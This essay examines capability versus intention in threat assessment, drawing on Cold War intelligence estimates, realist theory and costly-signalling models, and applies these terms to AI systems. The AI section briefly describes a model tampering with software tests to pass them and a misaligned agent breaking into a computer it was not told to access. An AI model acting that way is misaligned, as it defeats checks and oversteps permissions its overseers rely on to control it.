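# Capabilities and intentions in threat assessment, and whether the reasoning carries over to AI

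## What capability, intention and threat mean

Threat assessment means judging who or what might cause serious harm, how bad the harm could be and how likely it is. Intelligence agencies do this for foreign states and terrorist groups, and AI developers and governments now do it for AI systems. In every case, assessors must decide how much intentions matter when a rival or a machine is capable of great harm. Military planners have long advised preparing for what the other side can do, because it can hide its plans and change them quickly. Judging that advice, for states or for AI, first requires distinguishing several words that people mix up in everyday speech.

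### The terms

A locksmith lives across the street from a family. Her capability is what she can do if she tries, or if someone directs her to. For example, she can open the family's front door in a minute. Her intention is what she plans to do. She may plan to let herself in on Saturday and take the silver, or she may have no such plan. Her motive is the reason behind a plan. Debt is a motive, but a locksmith in debt might take on extra work instead of stealing, so we can't infer her intention from her motive alone. Opportunity is the set of circumstances that let her act, such as a weekend when the family is away. Vulnerability is a weakness on the family's side, such as a flimsy lock or a missing alarm, that makes a break-in easier or its results worse.

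Capability includes what an actor could acquire as well as what it has now. A locksmith who has sold her tools cannot break into a house tonight, but she can buy new ones tomorrow. American strategists drew the same distinction for states after the Second World War. According to *Intentions and Capabilities* (Steury, 1996), a CIA collection of Cold War estimates, they worried less about an opponent's existing forces than about its latent resources (population, raw materials, factories) and its ability to organise them. Capability also depends on the target. The same locksmith can do much less against a steel door, so part of what people call her capability is really the house's vulnerability.

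Detectives use a similar list: means, motive and opportunity. But as Charles Vandepeer notes in *Rethinking Threat* (2011), a doctoral thesis on intelligence analysis, detectives mostly investigate crimes that have already happened, so they know that somebody had both the skill and the plan. Intelligence analysts study the present and the future, and may spend years watching someone who has the skill but never forms a plan. Vandepeer also found that writers on intelligence often keep capability and intention and add opportunity and vulnerability. For example, *Converging Risks* (2026), a think-tank report on AI and global security from the Federation of American Scientists, treats risk as threat multiplied by vulnerability and by consequence, where threat still consists of actors with their intentions and capabilities.

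### Singer's formula

The best-known statement of how capability and intention combine comes from the American political scientist J. David Singer. In "Threat Perception and the Armament-Tension Dilemma" (1958), Singer wrote it as an equation:

Threat perception = estimated capability × estimated intent

Forty years later Richard Betts, another American political scientist, put the idea more bluntly in the army journal *Parameters* (1998): "if either one is zero, the threat is zero." A locksmith with no intention of burglary poses no threat of it, and neither does a neighbour who wants to rob the family but cannot get through a door. If Singer had added the two factors instead of multiplying them, the neighbour would still have scored high on intention alone.

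Multiplication also means that a given mistake about intent changes the result in proportion to capability. If the family misjudges a neighbour who can only get into the garden shed, it loses a spade, but if it misjudges the locksmith in the same way, it could lose everything in the house. This is one reason people who assess very powerful actors are reluctant to rely much on a favourable reading of their plans.

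Singer wrote about perceived threat and about estimates, whereas Betts wrote about threat itself. Betts is right about a deliberate attack by someone whose intention really is zero. But the family can only guess the locksmith's intention, and a guess of zero can be wrong. Some harms also need no intention. A locksmith who tries a new tool on the wrong door can wreck the lock. In a 1962 paper that Vandepeer quotes, Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee warned that a mechanical or electrical accident might launch a nuclear missile.

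Vandepeer says that analysts did not use the formula to calculate threats. Doing so would have been hard, because neither capability nor intention has a natural unit. Suppose the family scores its neighbours from 1 to 4 on skill with locks and on ill will. The locksmith gets 4 for skill and 1 for ill will, a product of 4. A clumsy but resentful neighbour gets 2 and 3, a product of 6, and so looks like the greater threat. If the family then raises the top score for skill to 10, because an expert can open so many more doors, the locksmith's product rises to 10 and she ranks first, even though neither neighbour has changed.

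One repair is to read intent as the probability of an attack and capability as the damage an attack would do. The product is then an expected loss, measured in money or lives, but the two factors still affect each other. If C is the damage an actor could do and p(C) is the probability that it attacks, given that it could do that much, the threat is C × p(C). As capability grows, the threat changes at the rate p(C) + C × p′(C), where p′(C) is the rate at which the probability changes with capability. The first term reflects the extra damage a stronger attacker does, which is what people usually have in mind. The second reflects the effect of capability on the probability of attack, and the formula does not determine whether that effect is positive or negative. If a silent drill makes burglary look easy to a locksmith who had never considered it, p′(C) is positive and the threat grows more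 than in proportion to the damage she could do. If a stronger actor feels safer and has less reason to strike, p′(C) is negative and the threat grows more slowly or may even shrink.

The CIA faced this problem in April 1950, the year after the first Soviet atomic test. Its *Estimate of the Effects of the Soviet Possession of the Atomic Bomb* found no firm basis for assuming that Soviet leaders then intended to start a war with a potentially stronger United States. It nevertheless concluded that an ability to strike American territory directly would raise the danger, because leaders who believed they could cripple the country in a surprise attack might decide to try. They would be less likely to believe this as American defences became more alert and effective. On this account, better defences would affect Soviet intentions as well as Soviet capabilities.

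Intentions also affect capabilities, because someone who has decided to commit burglary will learn to pick locks. An observer may therefore take lock-picking lessons as evidence of a planned burglary. That inference is sometimes sound, but many people learn to pick locks to work as locksmiths.

### How early Cold War agencies kept the two apart

Singer was describing something agencies already did. Vandepeer traces the practice in British assessments to at least 1928, and the US National Security Act of 1947 uses the same terms, defining foreign intelligence as information about the capabilities, intentions or activities of foreign governments and other foreign actors.

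British officials wrote much more confidently about Soviet capabilities than about Soviet intentions. In *Probable Post-War Tendencies in Soviet Foreign Policy as Affecting British Interests* (1944), the Foreign Office had little doubt that the Soviet Union would be immensely strong within ten years, but found its future interests and outlook far harder to predict. The Joint Intelligence Sub-Committee, which pooled intelligence for Britain's military chiefs, admitted in *Russia's Strategic Interests and Intentions* (1946) that it had no intelligence at all on what Soviet leaders intended.

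The Sub-Committee made a forecast anyway, based partly on capabilities. It estimated that Soviet oil output would probably not recover to its pre-war level before 1950 and that the country would make up its manpower losses by about 1952. From these and similar dates it concluded that Moscow would do its best to avoid a major war until at least January 1951. So although British analysts put intentions under a separate heading, some of the evidence there was about strength. They also used the word "intention" for motives, as when they wrote, "Although the intention may be defensive, the tactics will be offensive." In the terms used above, the defensive element is a motive, the wish for security, and the intention was the plan to surround the Soviet Union with a belt of subservient states by every means short of a major war.

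American officials sent a much darker assessment to President Truman in April 1950. NSC-68, a policy paper for the National Security Council, has a chapter headed "Soviet Intentions and Capabilities", which Vandepeer notes is paired with a matching account of American intentions and capabilities. NSC-68 stated with near certainty that the Kremlin had a "design for world domination" and was building the forces to support it. Its estimates of Soviet capabilities put the economy at about a quarter the size of the American one, and the stockpile at 10 to 20 atomic bombs by mid-1950 and 200 by mid-1954, but it warned that American officials might not know of every plant. For planning purposes, it assumed that roughly half of the bombs would reach their targets. An arsenal of 200 therefore meant about 100 delivered, enough to damage the United States seriously, so NSC-68 treated the date the Soviet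 stockpile reached 200 as critical.

Matthew Perl's comparison of British and American assessments, as summarised by Vandepeer, found that the two countries largely agreed on what the Soviet Union could do but differed over what it meant to do. American analysts inferred its intentions from Communist ideology, while British analysts gave more weight to its actions. Estimating capabilities and intentions separately showed where the two countries disagreed, though it did not resolve the disagreement.

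By then "capabilities and intentions" had become a standard heading. J.I.C. minutes from early 1950 record a discussion of a joint British, American and Canadian appreciation under the title "Soviet Intentions and Capabilities". One officer asked how far economic factors affected the date at which the Soviet Union would be ready for a major war. The CIA's *Soviet Capabilities and Intentions (NIE 3)* (1950) focused mainly on the same date. Such dates are easy to misread because readiness is about capability, and a rival that is ready for war in a given year may have no plan to start one.

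*Communist Capabilities and Probable Courses of Action in Korea* is an American estimate from the Korean armistice talks in which capability and intention suggested different levels of threat. Enemy troop strength had roughly doubled since the talks began, and analysts believed a major attack could come with little or no warning, but they saw no current sign that the enemy intended one. A commander who read both findings still had to decide which should determine where to place troops, and could not settle that with Singer's formula.

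### AI systems in the same terms

An AI model of the kind now in wide use is a very large mathematical function. It takes in text or images and produces an output that depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers start with random weights rather than choosing them by hand, then feed the model an enormous quantity of text and have it repeatedly predict what comes next. After each batch of predictions, a training program calculates how a small change to every weight would have improved them, and makes that change. Over trillions of words, the model picks up grammar, facts, programming and a good deal of reasoning, because all of these help it predict text.

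Developers then train the model on tasks. In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts at a problem, and a person, another model or an automatic check scores each attempt. The training program adjusts the weights to make the kinds of output that scored well more likely. Developers choose the problems and the scoring, but they do not write a goal into the model and cannot reliably identify one from the weights afterwards.

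That leaves room for misalignment, a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users want, which can arise without anyone intending it. If a programming task is scored by how many software tests the code passes, training will strengthen any behavior that gets tests passed, which can include tampering with the tests.

A model on its own produces output for somebody to read. An agent is a model that software has connected to tools and placed in a loop. The software gives the model a task. The model then writes a command, the software runs it and returns the result, and these steps repeat until the task is complete or a limit stops them. With a web browser and a programming environment, an agent can work through a long job without a person approving each step. An agent's tools count towards its capability, as a locksmith's picks count towards hers.

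A capability evaluation tests what a model can do when testers try to draw out its best performance. For computer intrusion, testers might build a practice network, give the model suitable tools and clear instructions, allow it many attempts and record how often it gets in. They may also switch off the safeguards that would normally make it refuse. A similar test for a locksmith would offer her a cash prize for opening a row of locks at a workbench. Opening a lock proves that she can do it, but a failure may only mean that she had the wrong pick or did not try. The test also doesn't measure whether she would enter a neighbour's house. An AI system's propensity is how often it behaves in a given way under given conditions, and measuring it requires separate tests.

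With AI, it is also less obvious whose intention belongs in the formula. The Federation of American Scientists advises policymakers to ask whether a proposal treats humans, humans working with AI, or AI systems themselves as the relevant actor. When a criminal uses a model to find flaws in a bank's software, the intention is the criminal's and the model provides capability. When a misaligned agent breaks into a computer that nobody told it to access, there may be no human intention behind the break-in, and it is unclear whether the agent has anything that should be called an intention.

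This affects whether people should presume that a highly capable AI system is hostile, as cautious planners have often presumed of a rival state. It also affects whether safeguards and legal duties should begin when a model reaches a given level of capability, even if no one has shown that the model, or anyone using it, has a harmful motive.

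## The argument for planning against what a rival can do

Armies taught officers to plan against capabilities before political scientists had a theory to justify it. The CIA adopted the practice from the armed forces when it began writing estimates for the whole government, and its staff soon started arguing about it. An early issue of the CIA's in-house journal, *Studies in Intelligence* (1956), contains much of that argument, in articles by the historian Abbot Smith and a contributor whose name the agency has blacked out.

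### From army staffs to the CIA

The unnamed contributor traces the rule to the years after the First World War. Until then, American intelligence officers were supposed to work out the enemy's mission and deduce from it what the enemy would do next. The army decided that this required too much clairvoyance and came close to urging officers to guess the worst and rely entirely on that guess. Shortly before the Second World War, an instructor at the army's Command and General Staff School supported the point with the example of von Kluck, a German general who had changed his mind four times in one day and issued three different orders, so that even a correct reading of his intentions could have been out of date within hours.

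Under the new doctrine, the intelligence officer (the "G-2" in army jargon) listed what the enemy could do. The commander then checked each of his own options against everything on the list before choosing one. If there was evidence of what the enemy would probably do, the G-2 had to report that too, although the contributor thought officers too often forgot to.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff dictionary that Smith quotes defines a "capability" as a course of action that the enemy is physically able to take and that would affect one's own mission. China's ability to send about 150,000 troops to Indochina and supply them there is a capability in this sense, while a count of tanks is not. The CIA had no battlefield mission, so Smith substituted U.S. security interests for the mission in the definition. He liked the concept because people can learn to describe what a country can do, and because doing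 so takes less "soothsaying" than predicting what it will do.

Smith also separated gross capabilities, what a country could do if nobody resisted, from net capabilities, what it could do against the resistance it would meet. Policymakers needed to know net capabilities, but military authorities objected to intelligence officers gaming out American moves, so no national estimate gave the likely result of a Soviet invasion of western Europe against the forces defending it. The unnamed contributor thought gross capability had no practical meaning, since without opposition the Soviets could do almost anything. German capabilities against the Normandy landings, for example, shrank between September 1943 and June 1944, as Italy left the war, Germany committed troops elsewhere and the Allies developed new equipment.

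### Why analysts cut the list

Any sizeable country can do a vast number of things that would affect American security. An exhaustive list would be useless because readers have limited patience, and Smith spent much of his article on how to shorten it. He told analysts to drop unimportant capabilities and, with more care, improbable ones.

Strict military doctrine forbade dismissing any possible enemy action as improbable. Some officers even held that a commander must treat every enemy capability as if the enemy were sure to use it. Smith called this "somewhat academic" and doubted that any competent commander had ever done it. Britain could have conquered Iceland, which would have hurt American interests, but analysts ignored the possibility because the conquest would have served no British objective they knew of. The United States could have launched a preventive war against the Soviet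 Union, but Smith thought any foreseeable American government would find that politically and morally unthinkable.

He made an exception for improbable acts with enormous consequences. Soviet leaders were unlikely to risk a general war deliberately, because it would probably have been disastrous for their country, but any estimate on the Soviet Union would still include its ability to fight one.

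To cut the list this way, an analyst has to judge what other governments want and what they would refuse to do. Smith knew that such judgements can be badly wrong. Few people had predicted that Tito would turn against Stalin, that Germans would support Hitler or that the United States would abandon isolationism. He therefore advised analysts to reject many capabilities as improbable but none as impossible, and to give policymakers two to six alternatives, with reasons, instead of a single forecast.

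Colonel Sanford Kirtland had gone further in a 1954 Air War College thesis, which the same issue reviews. He argued that the United States no longer had enough of a military advantage to block every move an enemy could make, so its officers had to estimate which moves were likely. The reviewer added that they were already doing so. The danger was that they might not notice, and would then present a guess about intentions with the confidence appropriate to a count of divisions.

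The unnamed contributor replied that a weak army can use the doctrine as well as a strong one. But the contributor agreed with Kirtland that officers using it were tempted to include remote possibilities, and proposed that every estimate have a short paragraph on the enemy's intentions and the evidence for them.

The contributor also noticed a common misuse of the doctrine. One officer, who later became a general, said he taught his subordinates to choose whatever gave them the best chance against the enemy's most dangerous capability. This cautious-sounding rule relies on a guess about intention, because it assumes that the enemy will use that capability. If a commander masses his troops on the road where an attack would hurt most, the enemy can come by another road. Under the doctrine, commanders were meant to find the plan that would best accomplish the mission against all the enemy capabilities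 on the list.

### The Pentagon's "capabilities-based planning"

Capability-based planning, which means preparing against what a rival could do instead of what it seems likely to do, is easy to confuse with "capabilities-based planning", a later Pentagon term. According to *Bad Idea* (2017), from the Washington think-tank CSIS, the US Defense Department in the late 1990s was designing its forces around two possible wars: a North Korean invasion of the South, and an Iraqi attack on Kuwait and Saudi Arabia. Some analysts thought this far too narrow. Paul Davis of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, developed the fullest alternative, in which planners would test forces against a wide range of plausible conflicts. He eventually called this approach "capabilities-based planning".

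In practice, capabilities-based planning meant planning without choosing a specific enemy in advance. Critics accused its supporters of ignoring threats, but CSIS replies that planners assess threats under either method and differ only in how many they consider. Later events supported Davis's argument. American forces spent the following years on counterinsurgency and scattered irregular wars, and the United States invaded Iraq rather than responding to an Iraqi attack.

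The two ideas address different uncertainties. American planners in 1950 knew who their rival was but were unsure what it would do, while Davis and his colleagues were unsure who the rival would be.

### The argument in five premises

Structural realists, a school of political scientists, gave a more general reason for preparing against a known rival. They explain conflict by the absence of a world government, and much less by the characters of leaders or nations. The school's founder, Kenneth Waltz, argued in *The Origins of War in Neorealist Theory* (1989) that states would arm and form alliances against one another even if each wanted only to be safe.

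John Mearsheimer's *Can China Rise Peacefully?* (2014) starts from five assumptions. States answer to no higher authority, all have some ability to attack, none can be certain of another's intentions, each puts its own survival first, and all are reasonably good at choosing ways to survive. The case for planning against capabilities borrows from these assumptions and adds claims about deception, time and cost.

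1. Outsiders cannot see what a state intends. Mearsheimer contrasts weapons, which analysts can see and count, with intentions, which exist inside leaders' heads. Hindsight may not help much either. Mearsheimer (2010), in *The Gathering Storm*, points out that experts still disagree about whether the Soviet Union was bent on dominating Eurasia. The contrast is one of degree, however, because governments hide weapons as well as plans. James Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, notes that leaders know things about their own military strength that other states do not.

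2. Rivals have reason to mislead. Sebastian Rosato (2015), in *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course*, a policy brief for Harvard's Belfer Center, says that a state planning aggression may act peacefully to lull its victims, while a peaceful state may act aggressively to deter attackers. Each therefore has a reason to look like the other. Fearon makes a similar point about bargaining, where a government that exaggerates its strength or its willingness to fight may get a better deal.

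3. Intentions can change faster than a country can build defences. Rosato separates a state's present intentions from its future ones and thinks the future ones are much harder to know. New leaders may take office, or the same leaders may think again after a new invention or a shift in alliances. Spies who stole a rival's actual war plans would learn nothing certain about the plans it will have in five years. One election can change a government's aims, whereas a fleet takes years to build.

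4. No higher authority will help. Waltz calls this condition anarchy, meaning that nobody holds a central monopoly of legitimate force. Mearsheimer calls it the "9-1-1" problem, after the American emergency number, because a state in trouble has nobody to call. Fearon objects that anarchy alone cannot explain war. Fighting is costly, so two rational governments should be able to find a settlement that both prefer to it. But a planner can accept Fearon's objection and still prepare, since the premise says only that a country under attack may have to defend itself.

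5. Being unprepared costs far more than preparing needlessly. Waltz makes this claim while comparing a world of several great powers, where he thinks the typical error is miscalculation, with a world of two, where it is overreaction. Miscalculation is worse because it is more likely to end in a war between great powers. Overreaction "at worst" wastes money on unnecessary arms and possibly leads to limited wars. That is a generous description of overreaction, given that the limited war in Vietnam killed more than a million people.

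If all five hold, a country should prepare against what a rival could do even while the rival seems friendly, but they do not determine how far those preparations should go. Mearsheimer thinks the safest course for a great power is to dominate its own region. Waltz warns that if a state becomes too strong, other states may arm and join forces against it.

### The cost of each mistake

The fifth premise is easier to examine with some invented numbers. Suppose an attack costs a country 1,000 if it is unprepared and 200 if it is prepared, and preparing costs 20. The total cost then depends on whether the country prepares and whether its rival attacks.

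| | Rival attacks | Rival does not attack |
|---|---|---|
| Country prepares | 220 | 20 |
| Country does not prepare | 1,000 | 0 |

If p is the probability of an attack, the average cost is 1,000p without preparation and 20 + 200p with it. The two are equal when 800p = 20, or p = 2.5%. At 2%, preparing costs 24 on average and not preparing costs 20, so the country is better off not preparing. At 5%, preparing costs 30 and not preparing costs 50. More generally, preparing is worthwhile when the probability of attack exceeds the cost of preparing divided by the loss that preparing would prevent.

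So planners can think a rival is almost certainly peaceful and still be right to prepare. If many countries each faced a 3% chance of attack and all of them prepared, about 97 in every 100 would buy defences they turned out not to need, but their average cost would still be 26 instead of 30. The lack of an attack therefore doesn't prove that preparing was a mistake.

The case is stronger when rearming takes longer. Suppose the rival is friendly today but has a 3% chance each year of turning hostile, and that once hostile it stays hostile and attacks. If rearming takes five years, a decision made today determines the country's defences five years from now. The chance that the rival will have turned hostile by then is 1 − 0.97⁵, or about 14%, which is more than five times the threshold. If rearming took six months, the chance would be about 1.5%, which is below the threshold, so the country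 could wait. With these figures, the break-even point is a rearmament time of about ten months. Two countries with the same opinion of the same rival could therefore reach opposite decisions because one can rearm faster.

The result is sensitive to the assumptions. If preparation costs 20 a year, five years cost 100, the threshold rises to 12.5%, and a 14% risk only just justifies the expense. If only one hostile rival in five ever attacks, the 14% falls to 2.8%, which is barely above the original threshold. Preparations can also frighten a peaceful rival into arming, a problem known as the security dilemma. In the case where preparing saved 4 on average, that saving would disappear if the preparations themselves raised the chance of attack from 3% to 5%.

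### What remains of intention

The calculation still includes Singer's second factor, intention, because p is the probability that the rival will decide to attack, but much less depends on its exact value. Analysts who put the probability at 3% and analysts who put it at 60% should both recommend preparing. They need to settle their disagreement only if some of them think the probability is below 2.5%.

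Some realists go further and plan as if the probability did not matter. Stephen Brooks (1997), in *Dueling Realisms*, distinguishes realists who think states respond to the mere possibility of conflict, among whom he counts Waltz and Mearsheimer, from those who think states respond to its probability. In the example, a planner who considers only the worst case compares 220 with 1,000 and decides to prepare, whether the chance of attack is one in three or one in a million. By the same reasoning, that planner would have had to prepare for the British conquest of Iceland.

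A realist could defend the worst-case rule by arguing that a state destroyed in war loses everything, so the loss from being unprepared is infinite and any possibility of attack, however small, justifies preparing. Slenzok, in *What Is Wrong with Mearsheimer's Offensive Realism?*, objects that this treats national survival as an absolute goal, which Mearsheimer's theory assumes without justifying. People and governments accept small risks of ruin to get other things they want. Military strength also depends on the economy that pays for it. Brooks gives North Korea as an example of a state that has put military readiness far ahead of economic capacity. A government that prepares for everything now may be able to afford less defence later.

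Brooks also argues that anarchy does not force a rational state to assume the worst. Neorealists need the further assumption that states are highly fearful, and he thinks their theory depends mostly on it. A state that weighed probabilities might sometimes accept a small military risk for a large economic gain, even with no higher authority to protect it.

Mearsheimer's account allows for probability. He writes that states fear one another when there is "some chance—even just a small one" that others are both hostile and well armed. In the 2006 interview *Conversations in International Relations*, he faults Waltz for trying to do without this assumption. He argues that if every state wanted only to survive, and all of them knew it, none would have reason to fear the others. He cites the political scientist Randall Schweller's remark that the concept of security would be meaningless in a world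 that had never known crime.

The interviewer then asked whether uncertainty about the future had justified attacking Iraq, since nobody could guarantee that Iraqi nuclear weapons would stay out of terrorists' hands for the next 10 or 15 years. Mearsheimer agreed that nobody could be certain, but said he had weighed the advantages and disadvantages and preferred containment, even if that meant living with a nuclear-armed Iraq. He expected the war to be a disaster. He also thought Saddam Hussein would not use nuclear weapons against the United States, because American retaliation would make that suicidal, and would be very unlikely to give them to a terrorist group he couldn't control. Both judgements about Saddam concern what a leader would choose to do with a capability, even though Mearsheimer holds that intentions are virtually impossible to see.

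These judgements could also change the decision in the worked example. If the country had good evidence that the five-year risk was 2% and not 14%, it would be right not to rearm. Rosato (2021), in *Intentions in Great Power Politics*, argues that great powers cannot be confident of one another's good intentions. Glaser, Kydd and colleagues (2015), in *Correspondence*, have challenged an earlier version of his case.

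## Whether a state's intentions can be known

Britain has more nuclear warheads than North Korea and keeps some of them on submarines that could strike any large American city. American officials nevertheless prepare for a North Korean attack and not for a British one. If they judged by capability alone, they would do the opposite, but they think a British attack is so unlikely that preparing for one would be a waste of money.

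### Strong states and threatening ones

In 1985 the American political scientist Stephen Walt proposed that states form alliances against the state that threatens them most, which may not be the strongest one. In his balance-of-threat theory, four things make a state threatening: its overall strength, including its population and wealth; how close it is; how well its forces can attack; and how aggressive its intentions seem.

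The Cold War alliances fit this theory better than one based on power alone. The United States was stronger than the Soviet Union, so states that feared only strength would have sided with the Soviets. More states sided with the Americans, and Walt attributed this to the Soviet Union's more aggressive intentions. After the Soviet collapse, no other country was nearly as powerful as the United States, yet in 2004 Walt still found no serious alliance against it.

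Geography explains some of this. Soviet tank armies stood in the middle of Germany, while most American forces were across an ocean. Walt's fourth factor is *perceived* intention, so his evidence shows that governments act on beliefs about one another's intentions, not that those beliefs are accurate. A sceptic such as Rosato can accept all of this evidence and still say that the governments were guessing.

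### How a costly signal works

A government's promise of peace is poor evidence of its intentions, because a government planning a war can make the same promise. Political scientists call such statements "cheap talk". A costly signal is an action that reveals intentions because an actor with other intentions would lose too much by taking it. An honest government need not lose anything by taking the action, because, as Yoder (2026) points out in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, the signal's credibility depends on what a dishonest government would lose.

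In December 1988 the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev announced a large cut in Soviet conventional forces in Eastern Europe, without asking for anything in return. A leadership planning to invade western Europe would have needed those troops, so it would have given up much more by cutting them than a leadership with no such plan. Charles Glaser and Andrew Kydd, American political scientists who developed the theory of costly signals between states, argue that rivals should treat such actions as evidence of peaceful intentions.

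In an invented example, an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that a rival is hostile, meaning that it will attack. The observer thinks a peaceful rival would make such a cut 60% of the time and a hostile one 10% of the time. Out of 100 such rivals, 30 peaceful ones and 5 hostile ones would do so. After seeing the cut, the observer should put the chance of hostility at 5 in 35, or about 14%. A peaceful speech, which every rival would give, would leave the estimate at 50%.

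But 14% is still far above 2.5%, the point at which preparing became worthwhile in the earlier example. If the observer had started at 5%, the same cut would have lowered its estimate of the chance of hostility to just under 1%, and the country could have saved its money. The signal is equally strong in both cases, but it changes the decision only for an observer who was already fairly trusting.

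*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), a paper on how the United States might reassure rivals who fear its AI, describes Fearon's two kinds of costly signals, sinking costs and tying hands. A government sinks costs when it bears a burden now, whatever it does later. It ties its hands when it arranges to be penalized later if it breaks its word, for example by making a public promise that voters would punish it for abandoning. Tying hands works well for threats, because voters dislike leaders who back down, but less well for promises of restraint. Yoder cites experiments in which the public punished leaders less for breaking assurances to a rival than for abandoning threats, or did not punish broken assurances at all.

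### Kydd's answer to distrust

A peaceful state may also find disarming too dangerous if its neighbours might be hostile. A hostile state may make small concessions to win trust that it can exploit later. Kydd answered both problems with a mathematical model, which *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020) sets out and tests. In the model, two states each choose whether to cooperate without knowing whether the other is benign or hostile.

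| Outcome | Value to a benign state | Value to a hostile state |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2 | 1 |
| It exploits the other | 1 | 2 |
| Neither cooperates | 0 | 0 |
| The other exploits it | −1 | −1 |

If two states met only once, a benign one should cooperate only if it thought the other was more likely than not to be benign. In Kydd's model, they meet twice. The chance that the other side is benign is t, and the size of the first round's stakes relative to the second's is s.

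A hostile state that cooperates in the first round gives up s, whatever the other side does. In return it gets a chance t of exploiting a trusting partner in the second round, which is worth 2. If s is greater than 2t, the state can expect to lose more than it gains by pretending to be friendly.

A benign state that cooperates in the first round gains s if the other side is benign and loses s if it is hostile. If t, the chance that the other side is benign, is below one half, the state loses s(1 − 2t) on average. In return, it gets a chance t of full cooperation in the second round, which is worth 2. It should take the risk if s(1 − 2t) is less than 2t.

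With a one-in-three chance that the other side is benign, both conditions hold when the first round is worth between two-thirds of the second and twice the second. Within that range only benign states cooperate at first, so each can recognise the other. Kydd showed that such a range exists however low trust is, and concluded that two peaceful states can always find a way to reassure each other. But the range shrinks quickly as trust falls. With a one-in-ten chance, the first round must be worth between 20% and 25% of the second. Governments can rarely measure what an arms agreement is worth to a rival that precisely.

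Yoder and Haynes had 321 people, nearly all undergraduates, play this game for small sums of money, and collected 8,046 observations. Each player knew the odds that the other was benign but not the other's actual type. Pairs of benign players cooperated most in the second round when the first-round stakes were intermediate, as Kydd had predicted. Benign players made nearly 85% of the cooperative first moves at the highest stakes but fewer than 60% at the lowest, where cooperation was therefore only weak evidence that a player was benign.

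Distrust prevented cooperation much more often than the model predicts. When the odds of a benign partner were one in three, pairs of benign players failed to cooperate 60–80% of the time, even at intermediate stakes. The players were students risking a dollar or two, so their behavior may not match that of cabinets risking a war. But the students knew the payoffs and the odds exactly, which no cabinet does, and many of them still failed to build trust.

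### Rosato's objections and the replies

Rosato thinks real governments seldom send signals this clear. In his Belfer Center brief, he says great powers rarely make deep arms cuts, because such cuts could leave them vulnerable and make them look irresolute. Buying only defensive weapons would not help, since states cannot agree which weapons are defensive, as they discovered at the World Disarmament Conference of 1932. Joining an international institution proves little when powerful members can break its rules. A state's past conduct is a good guide only if its leaders, their goals and their circumstances all stay the same.

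Rosato also doubts evidence about what kind of state a rival is. A government that wants only security may still decide that the safest course is to destroy its rivals. Nor does a shared ideology guarantee peaceful intentions. He counts Germany in 1914 as a liberal great power, and it fought four others: Britain, France, Italy and the United States. Historians would dispute that description of the Kaiser's Germany, and the example is much weaker without it.

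Glaser, Kydd, Mark Haas and John Owen replied in *International Security* in the winter of 2015–16. Haas and Owen had both written about how ideology affects trust between states. According to Yarhi-Milo's *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013), Haas found that most American leaders came to believe in Gorbachev's liberalism only when he proposed major democratic reforms at home, and that greater tolerance and respect for human rights had not been enough.

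Much of the disagreement is about how certain a government needs to be. Rosato asks whether great powers can be *confident* that others are peaceful. Glaser and Kydd ask whether a government can learn enough to make cooperation a better bet than competition, which may be possible even if it remains very unsure. The earlier calculation supports Glaser and Kydd's framing, because a planner needs to know only whether the probability is above or below a threshold. But governments may still be unable to tell, particularly when the threshold is as low as 2.5%.

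Rosato's fullest answer is his 2021 book. In a chapter called *Against Optimism*, he disputes the claims that governments can read a rival's intentions from its declarations, interests and actions, and that several weak clues can add up to strong evidence. He then argues that the two sides remained acutely uncertain about each other and competed for security in five cases that other scholars treat as examples of trust: Germany and Russia in Bismarck's time, Britain and the United States around 1900, France and Germany in the 1920s, Japan and the United States in the 1920s, and the United States and the Soviet Union in 1985–90.

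Later events support part of Rosato's case. Germany and Russia were at war within 25 years of the end of the period he studied, as were France and Germany, and Japan and the United States. Even if these governments had judged each other's intentions correctly at the time, their judgments would have become outdated. But Britain and the United States never fought again, and the Soviet Union collapsed without a war against the United States. In those two cases, the competition Rosato describes doesn't show that either side was right to fear the other.

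Yoder's 2026 article strengthens the sceptical case in one important situation, the rise of a new power. A rising state has good reason to cooperate while it is weak, whatever it wants, because open hostility could provoke stronger states into stopping its rise. In the early 2000s China had done little to challenge the international order, but American observers knew that a hostile China would probably have behaved the same way. Yoder concludes only that reassurance is harder than signalling a willingness to fight, not that it is impossible.

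Intentions may also change as power grows, which Patell and Guest call a "type shift". Scholars of China are now debating this. In 2025 David Kang, Jackie Wong and Zenobia Chan cited official Chinese statements as evidence that Beijing's aims had stayed much the same. Four letters criticising their article were published in 2026 as a correspondence on what China wants. According to one, China's tolerance for risk had grown with its capabilities, even if its aims had not changed.

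### How leaders and intelligence agencies judged their rivals

The signalling models describe what a rational government would infer from a rival's actions. Yarhi-Milo, then at Princeton, studied what governments actually inferred. Her cases were British judgements of Nazi Germany in 1934–39 and American judgements of the Soviet Union during Jimmy Carter's presidency and Ronald Reagan's second term. She drew on more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports, and on interviews with former officials.

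She compared three theses. According to the behavior thesis, observers judge a rival by costly actions other than arming, such as invading a neighbour, signing an arms treaty or leaving an international institution. According to the capabilities thesis, they judge it by the size and growth of its armed forces. According to her own "selective attention" thesis, leaders rely on their existing beliefs and on vivid information, especially from personal meetings, while intelligence agencies rely on what they know best, usually weapons and troops.

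For each case, she checked whether judgements of intentions changed when the evidence supposedly behind them changed. She then checked whether officials gave that evidence as their reason, to avoid mistaking a coincidence for a cause.

Intelligence agencies relied heavily on military inventories to judge intentions. American estimates in 1978–80 predicted that Soviet foreign policy would become more aggressive as Soviet military strength grew. Agencies that thought the Soviet Union was weaker also thought its intentions were milder. In April 1938 the British Chiefs of Staff estimated that Germany would not be ready for war before January 1942, and they treated readiness as the main guide to whether it would fight. Britain and Germany were at war by September 1939. The British evidence is weaker, however, because the Foreign Office, not the Chiefs of Staff, was responsible for political intelligence.

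Yarhi-Milo also found circular reasoning in the American estimates. Analysts used assumptions about Soviet intentions to project future Soviet forces, then used those projections to infer Soviet intentions. This is a problem for anyone who regards capability estimates as a way to avoid guessing what a rival wants.

Political leaders paid much less attention to weapons when they judged intentions. In February 1978 Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, sent him a table that sorted Soviet behavior into benign, neutral and malignant. It did not mention Soviet military capabilities. When Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, Carter decided the Soviet Union was expansionist, partly because he felt its leader, Leonid Brezhnev, had betrayed the understanding they had reached in Vienna six months earlier. Carter's secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, thought the invasion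 was mainly defensive.

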